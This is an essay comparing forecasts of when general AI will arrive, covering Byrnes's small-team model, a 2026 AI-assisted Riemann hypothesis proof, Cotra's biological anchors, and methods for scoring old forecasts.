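| First working version | FLOP for skilled human level | FLOP for strongly superhuman level | Cost of the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as Byrnes expects | 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 | $330,000 to $3.3 million |
| A thousand times less efficient | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^27 | $330 million to $3.3 billion |

A small team with one wealthy backer could pay for the top row, but only a few companies could pay for the bottom row. General intelligence may also improve more slowly with compute than skill at Go does. The commenter expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top human experts. At that rate, even Byrnes's low-compute starting point would lead to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

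The brain's evolution gives some reason to expect early versions of general AI to be useful. Evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to help the organism, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that helped before the whole was complete. But researchers who copy the brain could still get nothing useful until they finish, just as someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place.

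Byrnes believes language models won't reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", though he admits he could be wrong. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, so he has less to say to people who think language models will get there before any rival design gets started.

He gives two replies to the suggestion that AI will find the new design itself. He expects language models to help only as much as other research tools do, and he thinks the world after the discovery will be equally dangerous whoever makes it. The second reply is fair about the danger, but it abandons much of the small-team model. If finding the design takes a huge number of AI systems doing research, the companies with the most chips will probably find it first.

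### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved despite a huge reward, in this case a million-dollar prize for a proof. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Byrnes didn't know why nobody had found a proof, and he pointed out that one could take a lot of work to discover and still look elegant afterwards.

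In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. It did raise the share of zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Three months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude.

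Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a four-page statement and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked that the code proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked every logical step.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis builds on an older method that settled a similar question about curves using polynomials that equal zero repeatedly at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of transformations from another part of number theory. A version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and nobody,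 including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument.

Byrnes's basic point holds up well. A famous problem with a large reward stayed open for 167 years, and outsiders had little sign of the proof shortly before it came. He expects general AI to arrive in much the same way.

It is less clear whether the answer was simple. The only known proof is enormous, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. That sounds more like Hanson's picture of accumulated content than like one missing insight. But Lean code spells out steps that people would skip, first proofs are often clumsy, and Alpöge expects massive simplification. If mathematicians get the proof down to a few dozen pages, it will become a good example for Byrnes. Even then,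 a result about prime numbers wouldn't show whether intelligence has a simple core.

The proof is stronger evidence against another of his predictions. In 2025 he expected language models to remain "a mundane productivity enhancer", in the same category as search engines and programming tools, and never to become autonomous researchers. But a language model supplied the decisive idea in the proof, which a search engine doesn't do. The proof also fits poorly with the idea that language models are limited to existing human knowledge, since no human had known how to do it.

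Claude did have expert help. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) credits "judicious and patient prompting", and Alpöge is a serious number theorist. But most of the results that OpenAI published in October came from a single prompt, as Torres notes, and OpenAI's agents now finish many research tasks of a few hours on their own. Byrnes's prediction proved wrong for mathematics within a year and a half, and it looks doubtful for AI research.

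Byrnes can still point to work that a computer can't check. An AI doing mathematics can test each step of a proof in Lean, but no similar program can check a plan for a new business. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists AI's continuing difficulty with running a business among the year's evidence. Byrnes chose this ability as his test of general AI, and no language model has come close to passing it.

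### How far off is a new method?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even people who think language models will fail should expect general AI fairly soon. He treats AI methods as a family tree. In his view, general AI may not descend from the Transformer, but it will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning, so the missing method might be related to today's.

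Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last advance of a given size came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

P = T / (T + t)

The Transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of something equally important within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives an even chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He thinks the waits will probably be shorter, because there are many more researchers now and he expects progress to speed up again once AI can contribute to the research.

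The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as large as the Transformer, or more than 48 years for one as large as deep learning. Its estimates also depend on which advances are counted. Alexander's list has nothing between a network design in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the formula in 1990 would have expected the next advance around 2013, close to the actual date, but someone applying it in 1975 would have expected it around 1983, far too early.

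Alexander's argument about what happens after the discovery matters more for the small-team model. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a large company could give a new method all the computing power it needs almost immediately. He expects progress to continue from wherever language models stop, at about the same rate. Byrnes expects a leap, and the method he expects would need no data centre. Alexander also gives outsiders some hope, perhaps without meaning to, because he thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works.

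### Who is looking

Investors have put more than $3.3 billion into five companies that are looking beyond today's language models. The funding figures come from *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer.

| Company | Leading figure | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | World models that plan actions | Over $1 billion |
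| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project | World models of physical scenes | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero | Learning by trial and error without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind | Language models combined with explicit symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

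A world model predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. LeCun's version compresses what it sees into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel. A robot running an early version from Meta moved objects it had never seen.

Most of these companies aren't relying on modest hardware. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 billion would rent enough H100s for about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at full speed, more than three times the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. Human data also still matters to some of them. Cameron compares current world models to GPT-2, and making them much better will take far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

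Silver's company is closest to Byrnes's case on data, and Cao's is closest on budget. Cao's platform designed a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but when Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, its design was similar and looked passable to them. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find, so he wouldn't judge his case by how well these companies do.

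The big companies are also looking for new ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. A small team that published a promising result would therefore immediately face rich, attentive competitors.

### What would count for or against it

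Byrnes expects the AI he describes to look like a minor research topic until two years or less before it overtakes everyone, so the lack of a promising candidate today is hardly evidence against him. Each year that passes without such an AI counts against him a little. His guess of "probably 5 to 25 years" runs from 2030 to 2050. If someone gives his view a 50% chance of being right and spreads the arrival date evenly over those twenty years, one uneventful year would lower that 50% to 49%, and ten would lower it to 33%.

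Language models offer a quicker test of Byrnes's claim that such models lack something essential. If a descendant of today's models founds a company and brings it to a billion dollars a year without human help, he is wrong. A far cheaper design might still exist, but the first general AI would have been trained in a data centre. If training compute grows another hundredfold, which would take about three years at the recent pace, and the models still need people to keep long projects on track, his view will be considerably more plausible.

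The best evidence in his favour would be a program that starts from random numbers, trains on less than about 10^23 FLOP and no more language than a person hears, and does valuable intellectual work that no language model can do. It would then have to reach superintelligence within about two years and 30 person-years of research. A new method that first works on a very large cluster, gets most of its early value from being combined with language models, and improves over five or ten years would count against him, even if only three people had come up with it.

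## Which forecasting methods does the record favour?

Forecasts that extended a measured trend in computing have done best so far. AI builders' own plans mostly did worse, and participants in surveys and forecasting tournaments often expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. This ranking is provisional because general AI hasn't arrived, and the only forecasts of its date that have clearly failed are those whose dates have passed.

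### What builders expected

The Singularity Institute's forecast that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020 failed. Builders know their own work best, but they have a reason to predict early dates, because a distant one makes it harder to raise money or stay motivated. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic once predicted something much like general AI in two to three years, and twenty months later still seemed to think it was that far away. The commenter compares this to Elon Musk, who has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year nearly every year since 2015.

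Anthropic later predicted that "powerful AI", roughly as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research rewrote the prediction so that people could check it, and gave it about a 6% chance. It credited Anthropic for making a prediction but wanted interim milestones. The prediction may already have come true in mathematics. But in August 2026 AI was completing only about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work with just high-level supervision, so early 2027 looks too soon for the rest.

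Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, has a much better record. The blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036. Legg started from hardware, predicting that computers doing 10^18 FLOP per second would be commonplace by 2020. Years later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken the basic argument from a book by Kurzweil. The argument was that computing power and data would grow exponentially, so learning methods that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable.

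The hardware came later than forecast. In 2020 the fastest supercomputer ran at less than half of 10^18 FLOP per second on the standard test, and none reached 10^18 until 2022. But the argument about data and scalable methods describes AI since 2012 well.

At the end of 2011 Legg restated his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. He put its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, 14 and 17 years away. A log-normal curve with parameters μ and σ has its peak at e^(μ−σ²) and its mean at e^(μ+σ²/2). Dividing the mean by the peak gives 17/14 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.36. The median, e^μ, is then about 16 years, or roughly the end of 2027. On that curve, general AI had a little over a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so its absence so far is very weak evidence against his forecast.

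Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic sight, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. No system could do all of that by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it didn't process sound.

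Legg's date has not changed, but what he predicts for it may have. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now sees even odds of having, by 2028, an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies, three to six years later. If he meant full AGI in 2009, his forecast has slipped to the early 2030s.

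### Always twenty years away?

Moravec's hardware dates moved too. Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010. Ten years later, Moravec expected it in the 2020s. Yudkowsky credits Charles Platt, the critic Vinge answered in 1993, with the rule that AI is always about thirty years away.

For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for such patterns in a larger sample of 95 predictions that gave a date. The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. The dates differed widely, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

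In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with other people came from a spreadsheet mistake, and they agreed. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person chose a date, with "expert authority" as one of the options. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, the groups did differ. People working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than most outsiders. This doesn't show that the insiders knew more, since people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

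A survey can reach researchers who would never publish a date. In a survey Grace led in 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would outperform people at particular tasks. Their median dates included 2024 for translation and 2026 for high-school essays. Translation came roughly on time, but language models were already writing good school essays by 2023.

For general AI, survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave even odds that they could take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The date for tasks had also been 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Someone can therefore use the 2023 survey to support an early or a late date by choosing which answer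 to quote. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes only the 2116 date, along with a median of 2081 for general AI from a survey of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) is the best-known attempt to forecast AI from the compute needed to train it. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

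Her model compares two quantities. One is the compute needed to train transformative AI, which falls each year as methods improve. The other is the compute that the richest developer can afford, which rises each year. The forecast date is the year they meet. If the gap is k orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

t = k / log10(g)

Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. A low one was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. The highest was all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. The anchors in between were the compute needed to train neural networks that do about as much computation as a brain. Training takes more compute if each practice task is longer, so she calculated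 separate figures for tasks lasting from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra divided 90% of her confidence among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all were far too low.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the result as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, which was close to her overall view at the time. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

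### One wrong input

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the model did well except on one input, the growth of effective compute. The model assumed 3.6-fold growth a year, but the observed rate was 10.7-fold. The paper puts the compute gap at about 12 orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, closing it takes about 22 years at the assumed rate (12 / log10(3.6)), which leads to 2042, and about 12 years at the observed rate (12 / log10(10.7)), which leads to 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to slow once training used a noticeable share of the economy.

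Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed methods would improve about 1.3-fold a year, while the later estimate was 3-fold. She relied on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet but chose a slower rate than theirs, because many groups had worked directly on the study's narrow, clearly scored task, while nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Using the AlexNet rate of 1.7-fold a year wouldn't have helped much, as it shortens the wait only from 22 years to 18.

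The observed figure is also partly an estimate. Researchers can count FLOP fairly well, but the measured gains from better methods vary widely. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the wait is 16 years. At Epoch AI's guess of 10-fold a year, it is less than eight years. So the same model can give 2028 or 2036, depending on which study of algorithmic progress one trusts.

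The essay's comparison relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which reran Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Davidson asked when AI could readily do practically all cognitive tasks, and his model let AI speed up research along the way. Crox's figures differ slightly from the essay's, with assumed growth of about 2.5-fold a year and observed growth of about 12-fold. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude would take 30 years at the assumed rate and 11 years at the observed rate.

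According to the essay, putting the observed growth into Davidson's model moves its forecast for general AI to 2030. Crox's results show that growth alone is not enough.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox estimated that the best models in 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had put 6 orders of magnitude of compute between doing 1% of tasks and doing all of them. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation would need 2 × 10^32 FLOP, one five-thousandth of Davidson's 10^36. This lower requirement depends on his judgement of what the 2024 models could do. He reached his headline date of about 2030 by also considering faster and slower scenarios.

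Crox thinks this change is more debatable than the growth figures, and admits that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data. In his slow scenario, 2024 models can do 1% of research tasks, the gap is wider, and growth slows sharply, so full automation comes around 2036. In his fast scenario, they can do 10%, and full automation comes by the end of 2026.

The fast scenario has almost certainly failed, since people still set the priorities and direct much of the longer work at the leading companies. The central scenario, in which AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, has done better. Anthropic's figure for work done with only high-level supervision was 26% in August. The two measures differ, because Davidson's model weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020.

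A commenter at Astral Codex Ten doubts that one wrong number explains Cotra's date. The commenter suggests that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else to keep a respectable answer. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, replied that the AlexNet study was the only one of its kind at the time, so she had little freedom. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update found about five other changes that brought the date forward, so she did have some freedom. Those changes show that she could have reached an earlier date, but they don't explain why she didn't.

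### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky distrusted all brain-based estimates, including Cotra's. In his 2021 essay, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy suggests that the estimate could at least be a soft upper limit, since better methods would only make the date earlier. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance of how to build AI could also make it require far more computation than biology needed. He notes that Cotra's proposal already used ten trillion times the brain computation that earlier forecasters had based their dates on.

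Yudkowsky thought people could foresee that someone would eventually build general AI, but could rarely predict when an invention would arrive until about two years beforehand. People predicted nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He still believed Cotra's dates were too late, because he expected people to find something better before the 2050s if deep learning would take that long. He gave few numbers of his own, though Astral Codex Ten mentions a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that implied even odds of general AI by 2030.

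Cotra's dates now look too late, as Yudkowsky thought they were. But Alexander says this is because deep learning succeeded earlier than expected, and he notes that no new kind of method has replaced it.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, gives Yudkowsky more credit. It treats reasoning models as the kind of change he had in mind, because GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier models in the series used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. A commenter objects that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

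The reply also argues against averaging anchors. Multiplying rough guesses works if each is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But a guess with no connection to reality makes the product unreliable, and averaging it with others only hides the problem. The essay's writer used the technique to estimate the number of American car dealerships and was off by a factor of ten.

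Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the date. The reply compares this to an economist whose worst case is the Second Coming and whose best case is aliens sharing their technology. Even if those two cases cancelled out, a prime minister would worry about how the economist had produced the rest of the forecast.

That is a good reason to distrust the anchors, but the growth calculation doesn't depend on nematodes. It estimates how soon training will be many orders of magnitude larger, which was useful after 2020. The harder problem for Cotra's defenders is that Crox chose his corrections after seeing five more years of progress. A model that gives a sensible date once somebody corrects its inputs is useful for organising evidence, but it didn't help anyone who relied on the original inputs.

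The reply also concludes that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than Cotra's, but he took much less risk of being wrong. Cotra published probabilities for particular years, while Yudkowsky mainly said that her timeline was too late. The dates he had published twenty years earlier had proved wrong.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts made a year or a few years ahead are easier to judge. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

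The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Christiano had given 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI did reach that standard, which favours the experts over the superforecasters by almost four to one, and Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about seven to one. But this is only one question, and all of them thought the outcome unlikely.

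Forecasters did better when they had a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with results on five tests of AI ability. The median forecast was about right for two and fairly close for another two, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters didn't extend the trend because they expected the test to stay hard. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores in hacking.

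Extending the trend was not enough in 2026. In January Cotra, who had since joined METR, predicted that the best model's time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how quickly this came to look too low. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66, and by March she was guessing that the best model would exceed 100 hours by December. It may never be possible to score this guess, because METR doesn't trust its own figures above 16 hours.

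Cotra also chose ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI would do each by the end of 2026. She gave five easier ones about 80% each and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of mid-August. Of the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and could probably make a simple story game. It hadn't made a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph, and it wasn't clear that it had organised a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only one, writing a paper for a top mathematics journal, and it was far from being able to plan a wedding.

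If Cotra's percentages were right, AI should reach about four of the easier milestones and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August, it had reached three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the final count could still match her percentages well.

Longer forecasts can change quickly when they depend on such measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date slightly earlier again. It is sensible to revise a forecast on new evidence, but a shift of more than a year in one quarter shows that the evidence leaves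 the date very uncertain.

### Traps in judging old forecasts

Many forecasts are too vague to score. One of Cotra's concerned an AI-written paper that "could get published" in a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly had the mathematics in mind, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether a reader gives more weight to the mathematics or the writing.

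People also remember forecasts that did well. If 95 people picked years at random from a century, about five would land within two years of the right one, and those five would seem to have forecast well. Legg's forecast is more impressive than a lucky guess because he published it early, gave a range and kept to it. But anyone who looks in 2026 for an old forecast of 2028 will probably find one.

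The State of AI Report, a yearly review, grades all its predictions for the coming year. By 2026 it had counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Even a complete record like this doesn't show how hard the predictions were, and a forecaster who makes only safe predictions can score much higher.

There is also only one outcome to test each forecast against. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, that won't refute Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance by 2031, because events with a 10% chance do happen. Her forecast will have done worse than a forecast of 50%, which gave the outcome five times the probability. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031, hers will have done better, but only by having given that outcome a 90% chance instead of 50%.

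Errors in the same direction multiply, so their combined effect is easy to underestimate. If three growth rates are each 1.4 times too low, the total is 2.7 times too low, but if one of them is 1.4 times too high instead, the total is only 1.4 times too low. Most of Cotra's smaller errors made her predicted date later, as did her large one.

A date can also be right by accident. If general AI arrives in 2028, Legg will have named the right year even though the computers he expected by 2020 came late. He would deserve credit for his argument about data and scalable methods, but not for his hardware schedule.

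### How to score one

A reader can avoid most of these traps by scoring an old forecast in five steps.

1. Find the original wording, including any conditions, and decide what would have counted as success.
2. Check whether the deadline has passed. If it hasn't, score only the milestones and assumptions that have come due.
3. Choose a simple rule that someone could have used at the time. Divide the probability one of them gave to what happened by the probability the other gave.
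4. Check the reasons separately from the date, and count reasons that depend on the same assumption as one.
5. Look up the forecaster's other forecasts from the same period, including the forgotten ones.

The Singularity Institute forecast an AI that surpassed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, depending mainly on funding. Nobody had built one by 2020. The institute's lack of money only partly excuses the missed forecast, because the institute knew about that risk when it chose the range, and far richer organisations didn't succeed by 2020 either.

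The institute gave no probability, but Yudkowsky said he had widened the range until a date outside it seemed unlikely. Suppose that left a 20% chance of a later date. Alexander used a simple rule, Lindy's Law, to estimate the wait for a new AI method. AI research became a named field in 1956, so by 2000 people had been trying for 44 years. The rule therefore gives a chance of 44 / (44 + 20), or 69%, that they would need more than another 20 years. The outcome favours the rule over the institute by about 3.4 to 1, or about 7 to 1 if the institute was 90% sure of its range.

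Yudkowsky based the early date on a small private team, a cluster of ordinary PCs and a short schedule. All three assumptions depended on his belief that he had worked out the theory of general intelligence, so they count as one large mistake rather than three.

Yudkowsky's other dates from that time were also too early, though he did much better when he described what AI would be useful for.
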